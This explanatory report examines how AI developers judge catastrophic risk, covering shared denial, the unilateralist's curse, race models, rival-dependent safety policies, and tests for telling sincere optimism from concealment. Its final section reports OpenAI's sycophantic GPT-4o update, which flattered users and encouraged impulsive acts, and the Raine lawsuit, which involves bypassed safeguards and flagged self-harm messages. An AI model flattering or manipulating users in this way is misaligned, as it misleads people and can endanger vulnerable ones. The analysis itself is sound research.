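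The biggest doubt about applying Bénabou's model to AI developers is that denial is contagious in it only if continuing a bad project hurts the group. A dangerous AI system might injure strangers while still making money for its developer, in which case colleagues' optimism would make each employee richer. Staff could then see the danger clearly and release the system anyway. The problem would be their incentives rather than their judgment, and liability is designed to fix bad incentives.

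Liability would make the company bear the loss, but it would also make the truth more painful for the people who work there. In the example above, a large enough loss ends the denial. If a bad project cost each member 40 instead of 10, joining the others in denial would bring comfort worth 10.5 at a cost of 11, so members would face the warning. Bénabou shows that under other assumptions, a worse loss can push a realistic group into denial.

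### What can discipline judgment

Expertise seems to reduce these biases without removing them. Debaters with above-average experience showed a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the others, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. The bias evidently persists even in a community that knows about it, since tournament judges predicted it when asked and even overestimated its effect on factual beliefs.

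A company also has a reputation to protect, and its managers may face lawsuits or prosecution. None of the participants in the conflict-of-interest experiments risked punishment for fraud, which Moore and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results. They doubt that such threats would be enough, because the rewards for pleasing a client are immediate and the penalties are distant and uncertain. The imbalance would be greater for an AI developer if missing a launch date disappointed colleagues this week while the feared disaster might never happen.

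People cannot follow a professional norm against bias if they do not notice the bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes this as "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their realising how much. Norms probably work better when they require someone else to do the checking, as when NASA had a separate group test the shuttle's flight software.

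Dissent can end a shared delusion, but Bénabou's model suggests that a company has to protect dissent in advance. Once members have dismissed a warning, they may all prefer not to hear it again, and they can easily suspect the dissenter's motives. Appointed devil's advocates and guarantees for whistle-blowers make bad news likely to resurface, so members gain less by ignoring it in the first place.

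AI companies also employ people who joined because they worry about the technology. Hiring such people could help, since Engelmann and colleagues found that wishful thinking was a fairly stable trait, with a correlation of about 0.5 between participants' scores in different halves of an experiment. But the kind of worrier matters, because people who habitually expected the worst showed somewhat less wishful thinking, while those who felt more anxious about losing money showed somewhat more. Both links were weak, and statistically clear only when the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

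People with opposite biases can also balance each other. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, the two groups' private valuations averaged $13.7 million, and in the third they averaged $13.9 million, both close to the experts' $14 million. Both groups were biased, but their biases nearly cancelled because half the agents wanted a high price and half a low one. A developer's safety team could provide the same balance if its members had as much reason to find a danger as their colleagues had to dismiss it. If they own the same shares and are waiting for the same launch, they may share their colleagues' bias.

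## How competition favours low risk estimates

Rival AI developers all want to release their models, so they do not balance each other as the buyers' and sellers' agents did in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

Competition can lead to a dangerous release in three ways. Suppose five developers have similar models, each will release only if it puts the chance of disaster below 1%, and the true chance is 2%. First, a developer that initially estimates 2% might persuade itself that the chance is 0.5% because rivals are close behind. Second, it might keep its estimate of 2% but raise its limit to 3%. Third, all five might keep the 1% limit and judge the risk as honestly as they can, but honest estimates vary, and a developer that arrives at 0.8% will release while the other four hold back.

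Competition can lead a developer to knowingly accept a risk or to underestimate it. People who warn of an AI race often treat these as one problem, but they call for different remedies, because liability works best on risks that a developer sees clearly.

### Lower estimates

A rival's launch encourages motivated reasoning because it gives staff a reason to want a low risk estimate and less time to check it. It also lets them cite the rival's month of sales without a disaster, although this is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thought a 2% and a 0.5% risk of disaster per release equally likely should still give the higher figure a probability of 49.6% after one release without a disaster.

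A low estimate can also be correct if it covers only the risk a model adds to that from rivals' models. If a rival already sells a model that could help someone make a weapon, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. Suppose five developers release such models, and the first adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster while each later one adds 0.1. Four of the five can truthfully say that their own release changes little, and the first can too if it is sure the others would have gone ahead anyway. Readers therefore need to know whether an estimate covers all the risk a model poses or only the risk it adds.

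### When the most optimistic developer decides

When any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, the party with the most favourable view of it decides for them all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have released rabbits into the wild in the nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who reportedly thought a few could do little harm, had a dozen or two sent from England, and their descendants overran the country.

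In their model, a release has a true value V to society, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each developer's estimate is V plus a random error, and it releases if the estimate is above zero. Nobody is selfish, and nobody's errors lean in one direction. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a developer releases wrongly only when its error exceeds 1, which has a probability p of about 16%. The chance that at least one of N developers does so is

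1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The chance is about 58% for five developers and 82% for ten. If each of the five overestimated the value by 0.5 on average, the chance would rise to 84%.

The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research, run many of the same tests and hire each other's staff, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance of each error came from a common source, the chance that at least one of five developers makes a wrong release would fall to about 41%. If they all made the same error, it would fall to 16%, because they would all be right or wrong together.

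Developers who pool separate evidence are much less likely to release wrongly than developers who all make the same mistakes. If five developers with independent errors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would release wrongly only about 1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest sharing data and reasoning as a first defence. They add that this can be expensive, that spreading the data may be dangerous, and that people often still disagree afterwards.

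A developer could also correct for the problem on its own. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a developer that is keener on a release than everyone else should doubt its own estimate. If the true values of possible releases also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four developers is to release only when the estimate is above 1. For a release with a true value of −1, this rule cuts the chance that at least one developer mistakenly releases it from about 50% to 9%.

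For this reason, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common impression that the curse afflicts any group whose members act separately. But the developers in the model want only what is good for society. A commercial developer has much less reason to follow the rule, because it loses sales by holding back and a less cautious rival may release anyway.

The remedy also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. By the same arithmetic, if five reviewers could each veto a release worth +1, at least one would wrongly block it 58% of the time.

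The curse applies best to releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. The curse is milder when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can withdraw it if someone notices the harm in time.

### Who enters and who stays

The people making these estimates have also chosen to be in the industry. In an experiment published in 1999, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players choose whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. The top-ranked entrants shared $50 and the others lost $10 each. More players entered when a test of skill set the ranking than when chance did. Excess entry was highest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they forgot that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason. Many players entered even though they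 expected entrants as a group to lose money.

These players were overconfident about beating each other, which put nobody else in danger. But a founder's case for starting another AI company can also rest on a belief in being better than rivals, in this case more careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company's founding idea was that building AI carefully could reduce the risk from the whole industry. That may be true of Anthropic, but not every company whose founders think they are more careful than their rivals can be right.

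A company's risk estimate can fall when employees leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that, of ten employees, five put the risk of a disaster at 1%, three at 5% and two at 20%, for an average of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the average falls to 2.5%. Their next employer may become more careful. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised its safety culture and joined Anthropic the same month. But when worried people move from one developer to another, the companies' estimates spread further apart, and the lowest estimate matters most when any company can release a system without the others' agreement.

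### Racing with accurate estimates

Developers can also take too much risk even when they judge it perfectly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a very powerful AI in which every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. In the most hostile version, it also values a rival's success at 0.

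Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/n, or full safety if μ/n is more than 1. With μ = 3 and five teams, each team chooses s = 0.6 and knows that the chance of disaster is 40%.

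The other figures in this table come from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for better-informed teams, again with μ = 3.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can also reduce it. When teams know only their own capability, just the weak ones skimp on safety, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. If capability mattered much more (μ = 10), the risk would fall from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

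This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Sharing evidence about harm, however, reduces the unilateralist's curse. AI developers tend to publish information that worsens the race and does little to reduce the curse. Rivals can learn from the test scores in a launch announcement how far behind they are, but they learn very little about the chance of a disaster.

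Changing the teams' incentives works well here because their risk estimates are already correct. Five teams that knew neither their own capability nor their rivals' would take full precautions if each valued a rival's success half as much as its own. With the model extended slightly to include liability, they would also take full precautions if the team responsible for a disaster had to pay damages as large as the prize and could afford to.

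The model probably exaggerates the pressure on today's developers. It has a single race with one winner, whereas several companies now sell AI models of similar quality and overtake each other every few months. Losing one round is therefore far from a total loss. Some precautions also improve a product without slowing it down.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose capabilities it rates "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, adds that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

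OpenAI attached conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These conditions rule out simply copying a reckless rival, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. And if several developers each stayed slightly stricter than the least careful one, all their safeguards could still weaken as that developer's did.

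The clause may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement on 1 September, when it named the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

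Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, makes the argument at more length. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

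It does promise to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

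Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it may pause in other cases too, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it has not committed to it. The promises may matter soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, based more on what it expects from future models than on what current ones can do.

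These clauses also weaken the usual argument for trusting a developer's judgment, because a developer has private information about its own models but not about its rivals' safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

Each company's clause changes how much risk the company will accept, without requiring it to lower its estimate of that risk. The clauses are public, so outsiders can at least see the change. Anthropic's critics were still angry, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But a weaker promise that a company keeps may be more useful than a stronger one that gives false comfort because the company would abandon it under pressure.

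### How competition can reward safety

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says Anthropic has often seen it work in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. According to Amodei, customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in promoting the company, but the mechanism is plausible because AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

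Investors may reward caution too. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying its next model for safety reasons, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A single rise is weak evidence, especially since Amodei was also calling for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. The delay was six weeks, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), and investors might react differently to a delay of six months.

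Rivals have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic's policy also commits it to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and that it could adopt at similar cost. But a developer gains little by exposing a flaw that its own models share. Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate estimates, because they lose money if they charge too little for a risk. They set prices largely from past claims, though, and there are no claims for disasters that have never happened.

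Customers also have difficulty judging rare risks. A bank will soon notice if a model leaks its data, and it can switch to a competitor. But it can't observe a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic, and most of the victims would not be the bank's customers. Competition therefore rewards safety most where buyers can see the results. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards less safety is "very real", and wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI development.

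Market rewards also have to make the least careful developer more careful. If they made four of the five developers in the earlier example so careful that they never released wrongly, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 58% to 16%, which is the fifth developer's own chance. If the fifth also overestimated the value of its releases by 1 on average, the chance would fall only to 50%.

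## Telling sincere optimism from strategic concealment

Competition gives a developer a motive to believe that its model is safe, and also to say so without believing it. Suppose three developers each have a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and each announces before launch that it judges the risk to be low. Developer A tested its model, wrongly blamed the worrying results on a flaw in the test, and now believes the chance is 1 in 10,000. Developer B ran the same test, believes the chance is 1 in 100, and keeps quiet about it. Developer C cancelled the test because a bad result would have delayed the launch.

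Developer A is sincerely optimistic, because it believes its estimate even though the estimate is too low. Developer B is practising strategic concealment, which means stating or implying a lower risk than one privately believes. Developer C has chosen deliberate ignorance, which means not investigating a risk because the findings could be costly. Nobody could tell from the announcement which developer is which. The word "low" makes this harder, since Developer B could argue that 1 in 100 is low.

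A developer can also be sincerely optimistic and still conceal risk. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 100, the developer believes it is 1 in 1,000, and it publishes a figure of 1 in 10,000. Its optimism factor (k), the probability it believes divided by the true probability, is 0.1. The published figure is 100 times too low because optimism lowers it by a factor of ten and deliberate concealment lowers it by another factor of ten.

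### Why the difference matters

A fine for lying may deter Developer B, which knows what it is hiding, but it will not deter Developer A, which thinks it is telling the truth and so never expects to be fined. An independent expert might convince Developer A that the test was sound. The expert could tell Developer B nothing new, but publishing the expert's opinion would make B's claim harder to sustain. Developer C has not run the test, so it has no bad result to hide or reinterpret, and somebody has to make it run the test. The threat of liability may even discourage testing, because the results could become evidence in court.

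Mistaking one kind of developer for the other also does harm. If regulators treat honest optimists as liars, staff will learn not to write down their doubts. Regulators who believe a company that is lying will waste time explaining a danger it already understands.

People who study large construction projects have the same problem. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, distinguish honest mistakes and deliberate distortion from bad luck. Luck should also bring some projects in under budget, but in one study of major projects in 20 countries, nine out of ten went over.

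Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest asking whether forecasters get quick, clear feedback and whether they gain from being wrong. Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes every day and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts tend to be unbiased. Entrepreneurs who own most of their company would mainly be cheating themselves, so their errors are probably sincere. A third of them think they are certain to succeed, although more than 80% of such ventures fail. Computer game companies release enough titles to know how long the work takes, yet they keep announcing release dates that they miss. Announcing these dates discourages customers from buying a rival's game.

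Rail and road projects give a rougher comparison. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic predictions for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail projects usually compete for grants, whereas road funding tends to come in blocks. But rail projects are also rarer, so planners have less chance to learn from experience.

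An AI developer gets plenty of feedback about everyday errors, so if it keeps understating them, concealment is a more likely explanation than sincere optimism. It gets almost no feedback about disasters and has a product to sell, so both optimism and concealment could distort its estimates of those. This reasoning suggests which error to expect, but it can't establish which one a particular company has made.

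Optimistic estimates can sometimes be corrected without knowing whether the optimism is sincere. Britain's transport department adjusts cost estimates using the record of similar past projects. If it will accept a 50% chance of an overrun, it adds 15% to the estimate for a road and 40% for a railway, whatever the planners' motives. Estimates of the risk of an AI disaster can't be adjusted this way because there is no comparable record.

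### What insiders do with their own money

People who privately expect a crash are likely to protect their own savings from it. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used this idea to test whether the people who turned American mortgages into tradable securities foresaw the housing crash of 2007–2009. Bénabou had cited an early version of the study as evidence of shared denial.

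Cheng and colleagues picked 400 mid-level managers from the 2006 attendance list of the industry's largest conference and used public records to trace the homes they had owned. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and their incomes had also risen during the boom.

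| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010, in percentage points | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The last row compares what people earned with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Managers whose firms sold mortgage securities did worst. They were well placed to know what was in the securities, yet trading homes cost them 7.2 points, compared with 1.6 for managers whose firms invested in the securities.

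The evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other people is stronger than the evidence that they were more reckless. After adjustment for age and owning several homes, their extra purchases during the 2004–2006 bubble were statistically clear only in 2005, and only compared with the analysts.

The managers might have bought homes simply because their incomes had risen. Their average recorded income when buying was about $246,000 before the boom and $339,000 during it. But if they had known that the money would soon stop, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income, and they showed no clear sign of doing so. They also sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom soon afterwards, which suggests that they had not planned for a fall in income.

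Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have protected themselves by betting against housing, although this was difficult and expensive. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans were at the centre of the crisis, so a trader could have thought those loans were terrible and still expected prices to hold up in a wealthy suburb. Someone can be sincerely optimistic about the housing market while concealing what they know about a particular security. Lawsuits have since uncovered emails in which people in the industry called their own mortgage products garbage.

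The study tested whether managers were fully aware of a coming crash, but someone who was only worried about one might still have bought. Suppose a manager saw a 30% chance that prices would fall by 30% and a 70% chance that they would rise by 15%. The expected gain would be 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 30 = 1.5%, so buying could make sense.

Failing to foresee a crash does not prove bias either, since careful reasoning from the available facts might also have missed it. An earlier draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) hints that such reasoning could have foreseen this one, because it found that property lawyers, who knew the market but did not work in securitisation, did better with their own homes than the managers did. The lawyers may have been lucky, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness to the mortgage business improved people's judgment of it.

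### Private forecasts and public statements

A company's private forecasts can expose concealment more directly. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined the forecasts of Exxon, the oil company that merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections of future warming, in seven internal memos written between 1977 and 1985 and five papers published between 1985 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners.

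Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Ten of Exxon's 16, or 63%, were statistically consistent with the temperatures that followed. The share rises to 83% if each graph or table counts only once, however many scenarios it contains. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and the outside scientists' averaged 69%.

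Exxon's leaders sounded much less certain in public. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 internal memo described a strategy of emphasising scientific uncertainty.

The memo is better evidence of concealment than the accuracy of the forecasts is. Even if Exxon's scientists had predicted twice as much warming as occurred, the company would still have been concealing its view if it believed them and told the public otherwise. The accuracy shows instead that people who worked for an oil company could estimate the harm from oil about as well as outsiders, with no apparent bias in their employer's favour.

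Their working conditions may explain why. Ed Garvey, who did climate research at Exxon in the late 1970s, says in Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them* that the company did not try to steer his team. Many of the modellers worked with academics, and some published in journals where others could check their results. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments had less freedom to be neutral, because they had just advised a client on the price they were asked to judge.

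Exxon denies misleading anyone. A spokesman told Scientific American that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. Publication makes it hard to argue that Exxon hid the science from other scientists, but it doesn't show that the company was equally open with the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 texts, including newspaper advertisements. It found that the company's research and internal documents overwhelmingly accepted human-caused warming, while most of the public communications from Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt.

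A more serious objection is that the last of the seven memos was 14 years old when Raymond spoke and 28 years old when Tillerson did. The comparison shows what Exxon's scientists estimated and what managers received at the time, but not what either chief executive believed. Raymond and Tillerson might have talked themselves into doubting the models, in which case they were sincerely wrong even though the company's scientists were well calibrated.

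Supran and Oreskes have also given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and a law firm that represents several of the plaintiffs paid Oreskes for 3.5 hours of consulting in 2017. Anyone who distrusts their scoring can repeat it, since the documents are public. The selection of cases is harder to correct for, because journalists and lawyers look for damning documents at companies they already suspect. The Exxon case is therefore weak evidence about how common concealment is.

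### What the methods would need for AI companies

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, draw lessons for AI from Exxon and from the tobacco companies, which stressed doubt in public while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. They add that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those motives. (They also describe Exxon's forecasts as having "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the share of projections that matched later temperatures.)

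Researchers could try both methods on AI developers, but most of the evidence they would need is out of reach.

| Evidence | What would suggest concealment | Main difficulty | What outsiders can see today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sales | Executives sell heavily while calling a new model safe | People also sell to spread their risks or pay taxes | Trades by directors and senior officers of companies listed in the US |
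| Insurance | A company seeks far more cover than its public estimates justify | Customers or lenders may require cover, and insurers may refuse it | Very little, since policies are normally confidential |
| Internal forecasts | Written probabilities are higher than published ones | The forecasts must concern the same event at the same time | Mostly what emerges through leaks, lawsuits or investigations |
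| Internal test results | A company leaves out or softens bad results | The model may have changed between the test and publication | Repeat tests on released models, but not tests the company never mentioned |

Share sales are the easiest of these signs to observe, but they are weak evidence of whether executives think their technology is dangerous. Even when studying bankers, Cheng and colleagues preferred data on homes to data on shares, because loyalty affects how people trade their employer's stock. Homes were a good test because a housing crash would reduce their value wherever their owners worked. The value of an AI company's shares depends on its profits, and a model that injures third parties may still be profitable. An executive who feared a catastrophe that would wreck the whole economy would gain little protection by selling shares for cash.

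Sample size is also a problem. If one group buys 12 homes per 100 people and another buys 7, a study needs more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cheng and colleagues used public records to study 1,200 people, but only a few insiders at each AI company have to disclose their trades.

Internal forecasts would be far more informative, as long as staff write down probabilities with dates. But outsiders may not see them for a long time. Exxon's memos became public in 2015, at least 30 years after they were written. A similar delay would make the forecasts useless for deciding whether to trust an AI developer's next release.

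Test results currently offer the best prospect of distinguishing the two, because outsiders can repeat a published test on a released model. If they get a much worse result, the developer needs to explain the difference. Repeating tests can expose a false result but not a missing one. A developer that runs 20 tests and publishes the 15 most reassuring will pass every check of its published figures. To find the other five, outsiders would need access to the developer's records or a list of planned tests that it had filed before seeing any results.

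### Half-belief and missing tests

Suppose a manager thinks a model's chance of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The manager's real estimate is the average of the two, about 1 in 2,000. If the manager tells the public 1 in 100,000, that is about 50 times lower than the real estimate. This is concealment by the definition above, but it may not feel like lying to somebody who half believes the lower figure and can give good reasons for it.

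Asking a manager at an AI developer whether a model is safe does little to distinguish sincere optimism from concealment. Asking for the probability of harm is better, especially before the manager knows how anyone will use the answer. But people do not always have one stable estimate. If a manager tells a colleague 1 in 2,000 and a journalist 1 in 100,000, and believes each figure when giving it, optimism and concealment become hard to tell apart.

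A missing test can reveal something about belief as well. Suppose a clean result would be worth 2 to a developer, because it would reassure customers, while a bad result would cost it 10 in delays. If q is the chance of a bad result, the test is worth running when

2(1 − q) > 10q,

which means when q is below 1 in 6. A developer that thinks the chance of a bad result is 10% will run the test, and one that thinks it is 30% will not. Skipping the test therefore suggests that the developer suspects a problem, much as selling a house suggests that its owner expects prices to fall.

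A developer may have innocent reasons to skip a test. The test may be expensive or too crude to be informative, and no developer can test for everything. Deliberate ignorance becomes a more convincing explanation if a company abandons a cheap test after bad early results, or looks hard for minor faults while avoiding tests for one serious danger. Such a company can truthfully announce that it has found no evidence of serious risk, but the announcement misleads people who assume that it looked.

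### Whether a company can believe anything

People within a company often disagree. A planner told Flyvbjerg and a consultancy that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell the politicians. Garvey called the split between Exxon's scientists and its public relations "two-headedness". If a developer's engineers think a model is dangerous but its chief executive announces that it is safe, the executive's sincerity depends largely on what he or she knew and believed. An executive who read the engineers' estimate and honestly rejected it is an optimist, while one who accepted it is concealing the risk. One who told staff not to send such estimates has chosen not to know. If middle managers softened the estimate on its way up, the executive may be honest and the managers may be the ones concealing the risk.

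It is therefore usually clearer to ask what particular people believed than what the company believed. But people make decisions together, and a group's recorded views can conflict even when every member is honest and consistent. Suppose three executives agree that a model is dangerous if it can help someone build a weapon and its safeguards can fail. One accepts both points, another accepts only that it could help build a weapon, and the last accepts only that the safeguards could fail. Two of the three accept each point, but two also think the model is not dangerous. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An investigator who later found minutes recording the votes on each point could easily conclude that the company's reassuring announcement was a lie.

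A company's plans can also be used to attribute a belief to it. If a developer publicly calls a major accident almost impossible but sets aside a large sum to pay for one, it is acting on a higher estimate than it has published. Plans can mislead too, since the finance department may have chosen the sum without consulting anyone who understood the model.

Mergers also make it harder to tell sincere optimism from concealment. ExxonMobil complained that Supran and Oreskes's 2017 study had blurred the separate histories of Exxon and Mobil, and one of its vice-presidents published a comment on the study (Swarup, 2020). If one company did the research while the other ran the advertisements, neither necessarily contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes responded by examining 1,448 advertisements, and concluded with more confidence that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.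 In their 2020 reply to Swarup, they also argued that ExxonMobil inherited legal and moral responsibility for both of its predecessors. That argument may settle who should answer for the advertisements, but it can't show that the people who approved any particular advertisement knew it was misleading, because a merger doesn't mean that one company's executives knew about the other's research.

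## What the record shows about AI developers' risk judgments

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI company's staff believed before a decision. But companies, reviewers, journalists and plaintiffs have described a few decisions in enough detail to compare what the developer knew with what it concluded.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to launch it.

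OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company decided to launch the update because users had liked it, a decision it described a week after the launch as "the wrong call".

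OpenAI failed partly because it had not measured how much the model flattered users, but it also misread the evidence it had. People tend to like flattery, so users in the trial would probably have approved of the update whether it made the model more helpful or only more flattering. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial was likely to repeat any mistake those ratings had introduced. The testers' unease, though vague, was the only sign of the flaw.

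The favourable user data suited OpenAI's commercial interest in launching the product. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that this interest swayed anyone, and a charity might also have trusted user data over a vague feeling. There is no sign that OpenAI concealed anything before the launch, though it wrote the account itself after a public embarrassment.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because the harm was common and easy enough to see that two days of monitoring revealed it. The company has since promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when user trials look good, which may help with other faults that people can sense but not yet measure.

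### Shorter tests and the Raine lawsuit

Testing time affects how much a developer knows about its models. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that testing revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

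A clean result from a short test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a model's dangerous capability, and are equally likely to find it on any day they look. They have a 95% chance of finding it in six months, but only an 11% chance in a week. Automation could narrow that gap, so the number of days alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's testing got worse. If it did, OpenAI could have knowingly traded safety for speed, or believed that a week was enough.

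The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed testing of the original GPT-4o into one week before its launch that May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide cite that week in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which they filed in California in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google and overrode staff who wanted more time. They also allege that its systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

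These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the early launch was a knowing trade-off, because somebody heard the objections and went ahead. The flagged messages would be a different failure, because OpenAI would have had the relevant facts in its computers but nobody there would have weighed them, so the information could not have improved the company's judgment.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

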